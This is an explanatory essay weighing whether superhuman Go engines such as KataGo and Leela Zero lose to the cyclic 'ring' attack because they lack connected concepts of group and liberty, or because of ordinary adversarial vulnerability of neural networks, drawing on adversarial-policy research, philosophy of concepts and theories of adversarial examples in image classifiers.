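# Do the losses of superhuman Go engines show missing concepts or ordinary adversarial vulnerability?

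## Go, its engines and the attack that beats them

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and try to end up with more of the board than the opponent. Since the late 2010s the best Go programs, called engines, have played better than any human. In 2022 researchers trained a much weaker program that beat KataGo, one of the strongest engines, in almost every game. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a trick simple enough for a person to copy by hand. People disagree about what such losses show. The engines may never have learned some basic idea of the game, or they may only share a weakness common to trained neural networks.

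### Groups, liberties and capture

A stone never moves once it is on the board, but the opponent can capture it, and then it comes off. Capture works on groups, never on single stones within a group. Two stones of the same colour on neighbouring crossings (along the lines, not diagonally) belong to one group, and so does every further stone that touches them through an unbroken chain of such neighbours. In mathematical terms a group is a maximal connected set G of stones of one colour: a walker could get from any stone of G to any other along the lines without leaving that colour, and no other stone on the board could join the set. The liberties of G are the empty points next to it:

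L(G) = { p : p is empty and p is adjacent to at least one stone of G }

The opponent captures all of G at once by filling the last point of L(G). A group with exactly one liberty is in atari, so the opponent can capture it on their next move.

L(G) is a set, so a point counts once however many stones of G touch it. Three stones bent into an L in the middle of an empty board have seven liberties. Adding up each stone's empty neighbours gives eight, because the point in the crook of the L touches two of the stones. For eight stones in a ring around one empty point, the same sum gives 16, but the true count is 13 because the point in the middle touches four stones. Anyone who counts liberties by adding up local contributions has to correct for these overlaps.

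In this report, a cyclic group is a group whose stones form a large closed loop, usually around enemy stones. The rules treat it like any other group, so it is captured when it has no liberties left. Removing one stone from the loop leaves a C-shaped group that is still connected and can be captured in the same way. Human players find nothing exotic about cyclic groups.

A group with two eyes lives, meaning it is safe even if its owner never defends it again. An eye is an empty point, or a small pocket of empty points, that a group completely surrounds. An enemy stone on a one-point eye would have no liberties, so the move makes sense only if it captures something. If the group has just one eye, the opponent can fill all the outside liberties first and then play in the eye, capturing the whole group. This fails against two separate eyes because filling either one leaves the other open. A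 group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a safe group is dead. Its owner cannot save it, though the opponent may capture it only later or never.

A group without two eyes can still live if one of the groups surrounding it is captured first. When two opposing groups hem each other in and neither has two eyes, they race to capture each other. Suppose Black's group has b liberties and White's has w, the groups share no liberties, and neither has an eye. Each move fills one enemy liberty. If Black is to move, Black wins the race when b is at least as large as w. If White is to move, Black needs b to be larger than w. Eyes and shared liberties complicate the count, and sometimes neither side can move first without losing its own group. With or without these complications, a player who miscounts by one can lose a group of any size, and a player who doesn't notice the race can lose it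 despite a large lead in liberties.

The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under the scoring that most engines use, a player gets one point for each intersection they occupy or surround, and White gets a few extra points for moving second. Capturing a large group swings the score doubly, because the opponent loses the intersections the group occupied and the capturing player gains them.

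### How an AlphaZero-style engine picks a move

In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength without learning from human games, and then AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess and shogi. KataGo uses this method with many refinements. Its creator described it in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019).

The engine's core is a convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition. It takes in the board as a stack of grids and passes it through many layers. Each layer combines information from small neighbourhoods, mostly three points by three, so information about a distant stone crosses the board gradually, over several layers. KataGo adds a shortcut, global pooling, which feeds averages and maxima over the whole board back into some of the layers. The network's policy output gives each legal move a probability, an estimate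 of how likely a good player is to choose it, and its value output predicts who will win.

Neither output is the final word, because the engine also searches. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, and at each branching follows the move c with the highest score on this formula:

PUCT(c) = V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value estimate of the positions the search has examined beyond c, P(c) is the policy output's probability for c, N(c) is the number of times the search has explored c, and ΣN is the sum of N over all available moves. The search therefore favours moves that have turned out well so far, plus moves that have a high policy probability but that it has not yet tried much. An engine's visits are the number of positions it examines before each move, and more visits make it a stronger player.

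Ordinary program code, not the neural network, keeps track of the board inside the search tree. If a line of play fills a group's last liberty, the code removes the group, as the rules require. Search can therefore reveal a capture that the network failed to predict, provided it gets that far. It may not get that far if the policy output gives the crucial moves so little probability that the search hardly explores them. Even if it does, V(c) is an average, so a few correct evaluations at the end of a line may be outweighed by many wrong ones nearer the start.

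The network learns from games that the engine plays against itself, beginning with random moves. Training pushes the policy output towards the moves that the search favoured, and the value output towards the result of the game. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training data. KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point at the end, since a win or loss alone carries little information about where on the board things went wrong. The main run that Wu describes took 19 days and 4.2 million games, and volunteers have since continued the training much further. Nobody gives the network a definition of a group at any stage. If it has some notion of one, it learned it because the notion helped to predict moves and results in positions that came up in self-play.

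### What the network receives and what it has to work out

KataGo's network takes in more than the stones on the board. Wu lists 18 input grids of zeros and ones, plus ten numbers for things such as the rules in force. Several of the grids hold facts about the position that code has computed beforehand. Leela Zero, an open-source, fairly faithful reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, also has 18 grids, but its documentation lists only the stones and whose turn it is.

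| Input grids | KataGo | Leela Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Stones now on the board, by side | 2 | 2 |
| History | 5 (the last five moves) | 14 (seven earlier boards for each side) |
| Stones with one, two or three liberties | 3 | none |
| Ladders | 4 | none |
| Unconditionally safe areas | 2 | none |
| Points where the rule against repetition forbids a move | 1 | none |
| Extent of the board | 1 | no separate grid |
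| Whose turn it is | none (stones appear as "own" and "opponent") | 2 |

The three liberty grids matter most for the present question. They mark every stone whose group has exactly one, exactly two or exactly three liberties, and the code that fills them in makes no mistakes about loops. KataGo's network never has to infer that a group is in atari; the information is there on arrival. A group with four liberties and a group with fourteen, on the other hand, both come without any mark, and the network must tell them apart by its own means. (Cut-offs of this kind are a design choice. The network in *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) receives separate liberty counts up to eight.)

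The remaining handmade inputs mark ladders and safe areas. A ladder is a capture by repeated atari, in which the fleeing group gains a liberty with each move and loses it again with the reply, until it runs into the edge or enemy stones. KataGo's code reads ladders out and marks the stones that can be captured this way and the moves that would capture them. The safe areas belong to groups that would survive even if the opponent could make any number of moves in a row, which an algorithm from 1976 can prove. A cyclic group in real danger is not marked as safe, so this input doesn't give the network false information either.

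Wu trained a version of the network without these hints, and without two small adjustments for the end of the game, for about two days. It reached an Elo rating of 1168, against 1329 for the full version after the same amount of computation, and needed about one and a half times as much training to reach a given strength. The hints speed up learning, but a network can evidently become very strong without them, as Leela Zero did. Such a network has to derive all its information about liberties from the stones.

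### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) introduced the attack on KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They call the engine under attack the victim and the program trained to beat it the adversary. On the board, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its advantage comes from preparation. The victim is frozen, so it doesn't learn from its defeats, while the adversary can submit any position to the victim's network and read the outputs, though it cannot see the network's weights. Anyone who can download and run an engine has at least this much access.

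The adversary's training resembles KataGo's own, except that the adversary plays against the victim instead of itself. It learns only from its own turns, because the aim is to exploit the victim, not to imitate it. An ordinary engine's search models the opponent as a copy of the engine, whereas the adversary's search uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. This model is slightly crude when the victim also searches, because it leaves out the victim's search, but it takes little compute.

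The adversary starts from random weights and would lose every game to a full-strength KataGo, so the researchers trained it on a curriculum of progressively stronger opponents. The first was an early, weak snapshot from KataGo's training history, playing without search. Each time the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to the next snapshot, through 11 snapshots up to the strongest well-tested network of the time. The researchers then kept that network and increased its search from 2 visits to 4, 8, 16 and eventually 131,072, requiring the adversary to win 75% of its games before each increase. They also patched the victim to stop it from passing too soon, a mistake an earlier adversary had exploited, because they wanted to find other weaknesses.

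What they found was the cyclic attack. In outline it goes as follows.

1. The adversary places a small group in one part of the board, typically one that looks dead.
2. The victim surrounds this inner group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring. This is the cyclic group.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside, so that the ring has enemy stones both within it and around it.
4. The adversary fills the ring's liberties and captures it, and the supposedly dead inner group comes back to life.

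An expert player on the team went through one typical game move by move, with KataGo as Black at 1,600 visits. The adversary opened poorly, and before move 10 KataGo's value output was already above 90%, an assessment the expert shared. At move 20 the adversary began to build the inner group, a square of four stones. Elsewhere it kept to the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to Black. Around move 74 it began an encirclement using its dead-looking stones, and it took more than a hundred moves to complete it while KataGo played elsewhere. Up to move 189 Black could have saved its ring with a simple move that a person with a few months' experience might find, but it did not play that move. The ring was then lost, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

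KataGo's value output shows the same pattern across many games. In the games the adversary won, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that KataGo detects the danger but misjudges a close race, because its output shows no sign of a race for most of the game.

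### How often it works, and what it costs

The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of the hundred best players in Europe. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits per move, yet the adversary still won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version at that setting and 95.7% of 1,052 against the patched one. More search lowers the adversary's win rate, but it is still 72% at ten million visits per move.

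FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of the work, publishes its game records on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*. In the sample games there at 4,096 visits, most of the adversary's wins are by more than 100 points, and its two losses are by 155.5 and 231.5. These margins fit a strategy that depends on one capture and gives up most of the board to get it. The adversary builds its rings only on boards of at least 12 by 12, which are also the boards where it wins.

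The team examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, the adversary had obtained a cyclic group or was one stone short of one. In four, it could have captured the group immediately or on its next turn but failed to, in some cases because its search did not account for the victim's own search. In the other six, the victim broke through the encirclement, but mostly with moves that a player well ahead would make anyway to tidy up the position. So a KataGo win is not by itself a sign that the engine detected the threat.

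The team estimates that training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The true share may well be smaller, because the figure for KataGo is a lower bound. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6%, already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. The full training was still substantial, at about a million games and more than 2,200 days of work for a single high-end graphics processor of the type used in KataGo's first run. Nobody seems to have found the weakness by chance, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo daily for more than three years. KataGo's developer has since added ring positions to its training, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, could still train new cyclic attackers against the updated engine.

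The adversary that beats KataGo is a weak Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it by 36.5 points with one colour and by 65.5 with the other. The team then let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank, over more than 2,300 games. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. The researchers were looking for this circular pattern, because an opponent that won by general strength would beat the amateurs as well.

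### Beating the engines by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, tested whether the adversary relied on an exact arrangement of stones that only a computer would find. He studied its game records, then played the strategy himself with no computer help during play. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot run by someone outside the team and at that time the strongest bot available there. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he captured the ring in the remaining game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

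His win over KataGo at 100,000 visits shows the four stages. His inner group was in place by move 36. At move 95, he had set up the board so that KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring, and the engine's good play elsewhere therefore helped to close the trap. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and nine extra stones, placed on the board before the game began, and won at each handicap. A human professional who received nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent. In the nine-stone game, the bot had Pelrine's inner group surrounded almost from the start. He completed his own encirclement of the bot's ring at move 141, but it had many gaps. The bot could easily have made its ring safe or captured key stones around it, but it did neither.

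In another of his games against the same bot, the ring could no longer escape capture at move 189, though it still had a number of liberties. It was captured nearly 40 moves later. KataGo's inputs mark a group's exact liberty count only when it has three or fewer. By then, a group of this kind may have been lost for dozens of moves, so the marks can be correct but too late to be useful. These handmade inputs cannot be the cause of the weakness, since Leela Zero has none of them and lost in the same way. Players have since repeated the attack by hand on several other engines.

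The facts so far are agreed, but there are three competing readings of them. The missing-concept reading is that the engines lack connected concepts of group, liberty and capture, and rely instead on many narrower patterns that agree with the rules in ordinary positions. The adversarial-example reading is that the losses reflect the usual weakness of trained networks to inputs chosen to make them fail, long familiar from image classifiers, and reveal nothing in particular about Go concepts. The faulty-counting reading is that the engines did learn to count liberties, but by a method that works for groups that branch and fails for groups that loop back on themselves.

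## The case that the engines lack connected concepts

People who favour the missing-concept reading compare the engines with human beginners. A beginner who learns the capture rule from a few small examples, perhaps a single stone in the centre and a pair at the edge, can see without further lessons that it also covers a ring of thirty stones. They argue that a player with real concepts of group, liberty and capture would extend them to the ring without help, and that the engines' losses show they lack these concepts. The strength of this argument depends on what it takes to have a concept.

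### What having the concepts would require

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed what he called the generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad must also be able to think that John is sad and that Harry is happy. Otherwise, "happy" is for that person only an inseparable part of one thought about John. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn similarly observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They called this systematicity. A neural network can be trained to handle both sentences or only one, they argued, so its design does not explain why people who have one of these abilities also have the other.

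In Go, groups take the place of John and Harry, and properties such as having two liberties or being in atari replace happy and sad. A player who can see that a short wall has two liberties and that a ring is one group should also be able to see that a ring has two liberties.

This is a weaker demand than it looks, because it concerns which thoughts a person can have and not whether they are true. Someone who wrongly thinks that Harry is sad still meets it. In the same way, an engine whose network assigned twenty liberties to a ring with six would have applied the idea of a liberty to the ring and got the number wrong. To turn the losses into evidence of missing concepts, one has to ask for more, namely that the ideas give the right answers and work together. A reasonable version for Go is that a system has connected concepts of group, liberty and capture if it computes some internal quantity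 ℓ(G) for each group G such that

1. ℓ(G) rises and falls with the true number of liberties, whatever the shape of G, and
2. the system's moves and forecasts depend on ℓ(G), again whatever the shape, so that both change when a large group runs out of liberties.

The important part of the standard is "whatever the shape". A network might have a few hundred separate detectors, such as one for short walls and another for clumps in the corner, that together are right about nearly every group in normal play. It would still fail the standard, because nothing would carry over to a shape that had no detector.

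The standard does not require the concept of a ring. Someone who counts each empty point next to a group once gets the right number for a ring-shaped group, even without noticing that it is a ring.

### Who argues that the concepts are missing

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the researchers behind the attack on KataGo. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee, he wrote that adversarial images are in some sense "unnatural", whereas an average human player can beat the Go programs with an unusual but legal style of play that would give a human opponent no difficulty. He concluded that the superhuman performance of deep learning systems "may sometimes be illusory", because these systems may fail to generalise to situations unlike their training data. His claim is about generalisation,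 and he does not mention concepts.

A stronger version appeared in the Financial Times in February 2023. The article, which Daily Kos' *A man beat a machine at Go* reposts, gives Russell's view that such systems can "understand" only specific situations they have met before. This can't be literally true, because Go has something like 10^172 possible positions, and the 4.2 million games of KataGo's first main run can have covered only about a billion of them. After the opening, practically every position is new to the engine, and it usually plays such positions better than any human. KataGo generalises very well, but not to rings, and that difference needs explaining.

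Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, had similar doubts. In *David beats Go-liath*, he recalls wondering whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go" or relied partly on massive data without true depth, and how it would cope with odd styles of play. He also calls the wins adversarial attacks, so he evidently does not think the missing-concept and adversarial-example readings conflict.

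The gap he has in mind has precedent outside Go. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which models answered new examples perfectly when these came from the same distribution as the training data, but fell to chance level on examples from another distribution. Nobody had chosen those examples to make the models fail. A model can therefore score perfectly without having learned the rule behind the task.

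Among the technical papers, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* comes closest to a claim about concepts when it says that the best engines "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn", even after training on many positions where that feature decides the game. This claim is about ring shapes rather than liberties or groups, and a player with a general idea of liberties does not need to recognise rings. Lacking the feature can only hurt an engine whose method of judging groups depends on their shape, so the deeper fault, if there is one, would be in that method.

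The fullest statement of this case is a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Its author recalls that learning Go mostly meant getting better at recognising liberties, live groups and dead groups. Go has few concepts, and the author had been "utterly certain" that AlphaGo and its successors would learn these robustly. After the losses, the author concluded that the engine had "learned something pretty similar that generalized well enough during training" but did not withstand attack. The author counts this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learning systems tend to arrive at the same basic concepts because those concepts are the useful ones.

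The same post advises attackers to start filling the ring's liberties even when a count of the capturing race suggests they can't possibly win, because the engine will play elsewhere instead of fighting. This advice would often fail if the engine misjudged the race by only a liberty or two.

### KataGo's forecasts during a loss

Wang and colleagues also measured how wrong KataGo's forecasts were at each stage of a game. They used binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for forecasts of yes-or-no events. If the forecast gave probability p to the result that then occurred, the penalty is

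−ln(p)

A forecast of 99% that turns out right receives a penalty of 0.01, and a forecast of 50% receives 0.69. If a player is 99% sure of winning and then loses, the penalty is 4.6. The researchers averaged this penalty over many games that KataGo, at 4,096 visits, played against the adversary, and compared it with the penalty in games that KataGo played against itself.

In the games the adversary won, KataGo's penalty was above the self-play level for most of the game and fell close to it only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. This is consistent with the finding that the forecast often collapses just one move before the capture, because play can continue for dozens of moves after the capture.

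In one game that the researchers picked at random, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances swung up and down between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss. The players were fighting a ko, in which each side could recapture a single stone forever if the rules did not force a player to move elsewhere first. The ko plausibly caused the swings by delaying the capture, so that KataGo's search reached it on some turns and missed it on others. The adversary's forecast was less confident and changed much more slowly.

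The adversary learned its forecasts from games against KataGo, so it may have learned only that KataGo tends to lose from such positions. It could learn this without being able to count liberties. The forecasts therefore don't show that the adversary's network, which resembles KataGo's, had the concept that KataGo's lacked.

The curve is good evidence that KataGo's network did not link the state of the ring to the result of the game, but weaker evidence about why. Image classifiers also often assign high confidence to wrong answers on adversarial examples, and few people would explain each of those errors by a missing concept.

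### The argument step by step

The case as a whole can be set out like this:

1. The danger to the ring follows from the ordinary rules of capture, and a beginner can learn to see it and respond.
2. A player with connected concepts of group, liberty and capture would apply them to the ring, unless something got in the way.
3. KataGo typically neither defends the ring nor lowers its forecast until it is too late.
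4. Nothing got in the way.
5. So KataGo does not have connected concepts of group, liberty and capture.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the games establish the third. The first is also well supported if it is about defending against the attack, since *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that people can easily tell novices how to do so. It is less well supported if it is about carrying out the attack. Russell's "average human player" was Pelrine, who according to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* was probably a 6 dan amateur when he was active, about equal to an international master in chess. But the argument doesn't need the attack to be easy to carry out.

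A comment by Wu, KataGo's creator, under that post supports the second premise. He estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years, and Go commentators usually treat it as news. Human players therefore get almost no practice with such groups but handle them anyway, and it is hard to see how they could do so except by applying what they know about groups in general. The engines also get little practice with them, so rarity alone does not explain why humans cope and engines do not.

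The fourth premise is the one that critics should attack.

### Could the engines have the concepts and still lose?

In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. Tired or distracted people make grammatical mistakes that they would correct if they heard a recording. Similarly, strong Go players who are short of time sometimes overlook an atari, even though they know what an atari is.

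Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply the distinction to AI in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024). They warn against treating every failure by a language model as proof that it lacks the ability being tested. A model may have the ability and still fail because the test also demands something unrelated, because the model has too little computation available to use the ability, or because another process inside the model interferes. One can ask whether any of these explanations also applies to KataGo's losses.

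KataGo's value output forecasts the winner rather than counting liberties, so its errors might come from the extra demands of forecasting. It has to weigh the ring against everything else on the board, and a network might count the ring's liberties well but do this weighing badly. This is hard to believe when the ring is large enough to decide the game. KataGo's moves also fail to defend the ring, although choosing a move and forecasting the winner are different tasks.

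A shortage of computation doesn't seem to explain the losses. A network with a fixed number of layers might be unable to assess a large group, but search gives KataGo far more computation, and the adversary still won most games at ten million visits per move. The group's size doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. Wu reports that in many of these positions the misjudgement disappears when he edits the board so that the surrounding group no longer closes into a ring, even though the stones inside remain surrounded.

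The remaining explanation is interference, which games alone can't rule out. In ordinary self-play, a big group around a few dead-looking stones is nearly always safe. The network may have learned this as a shortcut, which may override a correct liberty count made elsewhere in the network. The engine would then have a working concept of liberties but fail to use it when choosing moves that involve rings.

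This objection refutes the claim that the engines have no idea of a liberty, but it does not show that their ideas are connected. A tired speaker recovers after a night's sleep, and a player who overlooked an atari sees it once someone points it out, but the frozen network has no such better state. Given the same ring again, it makes essentially the same misjudgement, in game after game and for any opponent who knows the trick. An idea that is permanently cut off from a whole class of groups fails the second condition of the standard above, even if the counting itself is perfect.

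### KataGo receives small liberty counts

Another difficulty, specific to KataGo, is that its code gives the network exact liberty counts up to three, so it makes little sense to say without qualification that KataGo lacks the concept of a liberty.

This narrows the claim but also gives it some of its best support. The adversary can fill only one liberty per move, so the ring must go through three, two and one liberties before it is captured, and each time the code marks every stone in it. In games where KataGo's win forecast stays above 99% until one move before the capture, the network must have received some of these marks, which gave the correct liberty count, without using them to forecast the loss.

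Part of this has an ordinary explanation. Groups with two or three liberties are common in normal play and often in no danger, because they can connect to a safe group or capture something. A network therefore has to combine the marks with a judgement of whether the group has any way out. Perhaps KataGo gets that judgement wrong, and overestimates the ring's safety by enough to outweigh the marks. Either way, KataGo has the liberty count in the last few moves before the capture, and the fault lies somewhere between that count and its forecast.

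Leela Zero can't have exactly this fault, because its network receives no liberty counts. Its losses could come from an inaccurate count, an accurate count that doesn't affect its outputs, or the lack of a general count. Both engines lose to the same strategy, but possibly for different reasons.

### No concept, an unconnected concept or a slightly wrong one

People who say the engines don't understand groups may mean quite different things, some much easier to defend than others.

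The most extreme version of this case is that the engines have no concept of a group at all. In *Human Beats Top Go Computer*, a thread on a computer chess forum, towforce (2023) argues that the programs do not understand "the simple concept of a group of stones" and that neural networks store many shallow patterns instead of a few deep ones. Another member replies that the programs have a much deeper positional understanding than people do. The extreme claim is hard to reconcile with the engines' normal play, because a program with nothing resembling an idea of groups and liberties would be unlikely to beat every professional at a game full of close capturing races. A possible reply is that there are enough shallow patterns to cover nearly everything. But if the patterns give the right answer for groups of almost all shapes, sizes and locations, it is hard to say how they differ from a concept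 with an exception.

A second claim, which matches the phrase "connected concepts", is that the engines have concepts of group, liberty and capture but fail to connect them in some positions. The network might represent that a ring has two liberties without treating it as a group about to die, or it might evaluate each stretch of the ring separately, even though the whole ring lives or dies together. This claim fits the existing evidence better than the blunter one because it allows for the engines' strength in ordinary races and would explain why the forecasts stay high although the liberty marks are there.

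The third claim is that the concepts are all there and properly linked, but one of them is slightly wrong. People often make mistakes of this sort, and we don't normally conclude that they lack the concept. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), the philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a patient who believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints, but his belief is still about arthritis, and his doctor can correct it. The comparison with an engine is imperfect, because Burge's patient shares the word with his doctor and will accept the doctor's definition, while nothing outside the network fixes what its internal quantities are supposed to mean. Still, if KataGo had a quantity that equalled the number of liberties for every group except large rings, and if its moves depended on that quantity throughout, it would be fair to say that KataGo has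 a slightly wrong idea of a liberty.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggests that KataGo may almost have the concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could remove. Its author would find that reassuring. The worrying alternative would be "a huge field of miscalibrations", in which every repair leaves room for another exploit. The author also doubts that a flawed liberty count can be the whole explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replies that this success supports that explanation, because if KataGo handles inner liberties without a large ring and consistently fails with one, the ring must make the difference.

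Wu's point counts heavily against the view that the engines have no concept of a liberty, and somewhat in favour of a single, specific error. It does less to show whether the engines miscount liberties or count them correctly but fail to use the count in their outputs, since either fault could be limited to groups that close on themselves. However, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* found that what an engine had learned about one kind of ring did not seem to carry over smoothly to others, although people see little difference between them. A single bug would more naturally affect all rings alike, and an engine that had corrected it should not need to learn each variant separately.

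## The case that these are ordinary adversarial examples

Many kinds of neural networks fail on inputs that someone has chosen to make them fail. On the adversarial-example reading, KataGo's lost rings are another case of this and show nothing special about its grasp of groups or liberties. This reading is attractive because it lets us accept that an engine is both superhuman and beatable without a theory of what the engine understands. But researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and some explain them by missing concepts.

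### Searching for a change that causes an error

To an image classifier, a picture x is a long list of pixel brightnesses, which the classifier turns into a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the loss L, a number that is large when the correct label y gets a low probability. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture instead, to make the loss as large as possible:

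maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change, one number per pixel, and ε limits its size. Under the most common measure of size, no pixel may change by more than ε. We call x + δ an adversarial example if the classifier labels x correctly but x + δ wrongly, and a person would give both the same label.

An attacker who has the weights can calculate which way to shift each pixel. The simplest method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), shifts every pixel up or down by ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps. An attacker without the weights can still submit pictures and use the outputs to improve them by trial and error.

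One of the classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The pictures have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means a 7, the weights have an average size of 0.05, and a particular 7 has a total of +5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. The attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.25 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by 0.25. Each shift takes 0.0125 off the total on average, so the 784 shifts together take off 9.8. The total falls to −4.8, and the probability of a 7 falls to 0.8%. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.35.

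The weights and the total in this example are invented, but the real classifier was also fooled. At ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read the digits. Photographs need much smaller changes. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest brightness step an ordinary digital image can record, they got a leading classifier of the time to change its answer from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

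### What the explanations imply about concepts

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the best-known explanation of adversarial examples. They argue that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so that many tiny changes to a picture with thousands of pixels add up to a large change in the network's output. This would be true whatever the network had learned, so the explanation seems to have no bearing on concepts. But they also held something close to a missing-concept reading, concluding that vulnerable classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label".

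Later work has weakened the strict form of the linear explanation. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that pictures and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Many small changes to the input can still add up in a network that is only roughly linear, even an untrained one. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a single step made up of such changes produces adversarial examples for fully connected networks with random weights. Because this weakness can exist before any training, it is poor evidence of what a trained network failed to learn.

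Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause in the data. For them a feature is any number f(x) that one can compute from a picture. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when it agrees with the label on average, and robust when some agreement remains after an attacker has done their worst:

useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

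robust: E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argues that pictures contain many features that help a network classify them but that tiny changes can alter. The researchers changed a picture of a dog very slightly until a standard classifier labelled it a cat, then gave it the label "cat". They built a whole training set like this, in which nearly every label looked wrong to a human. A new network trained on that set still did well on unaltered pictures with correct labels, so the tiny changes must have carried real information about cats. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any information that helps, not just features such as ears and tails.

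According to Ilyas and colleagues, the network has learned something true about pictures of cats, though it isn't what people mean by "cat". It may be hard to separate from the human concept. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes fragile features that respond to small patterns which look meaningless alone but are entangled with patterns that people recognise.

A newer explanation concerns the way networks store features. A layer with 500 dimensions can represent thousands of features if only a few are active at once, but the directions that stand for them then have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, the network's reading of feature j is

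reading(j) = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

On ordinary inputs the sum stays small. But suppose feature j has an overlap of 0.1 with each of twenty other features. An attacker who raises each of the twenty by 0.5 raises the reading of feature j by 1.0, even though feature j is absent.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks whose overlaps they could calculate. A standard search found attacks that closely matched those they had derived from the overlaps. The share of attacks that also worked on a second network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' features became more similarly arranged. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. More crowding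 made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the crowding. They could not control crowding in an image classifier of realistic size, so there they could show only the second effect, and only indirectly. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial examples.

Superposition is the explanation least compatible with missing concepts. A network could represent a feature well and compute it wrongly only when an attacker activates the features that overlap with it. In the same way, a Go network that represents liberties accurately might miscount them when a ring position activates many other features at once. This would be one mechanism for the interference that games alone can't rule out, as the previous section explained.

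### Image classifiers are still vulnerable

Image classifiers still fail on images with small, well-chosen changes, despite more than a decade of work on defences. The standard defence is adversarial training. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with a fixed set of strong attacks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench lists 98 models for the main test on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and 30 for ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories.

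Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, selected four high-performing ImageNet classifiers defended against adversarial attacks. These classify 71% to 80% of unaltered photographs correctly. Their accuracy falls to between 42% and 62% if an attacker may shift each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels, a change that is hard to see. The defence is therefore partial, and it also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, where comparable undefended networks reach the mid-80s.

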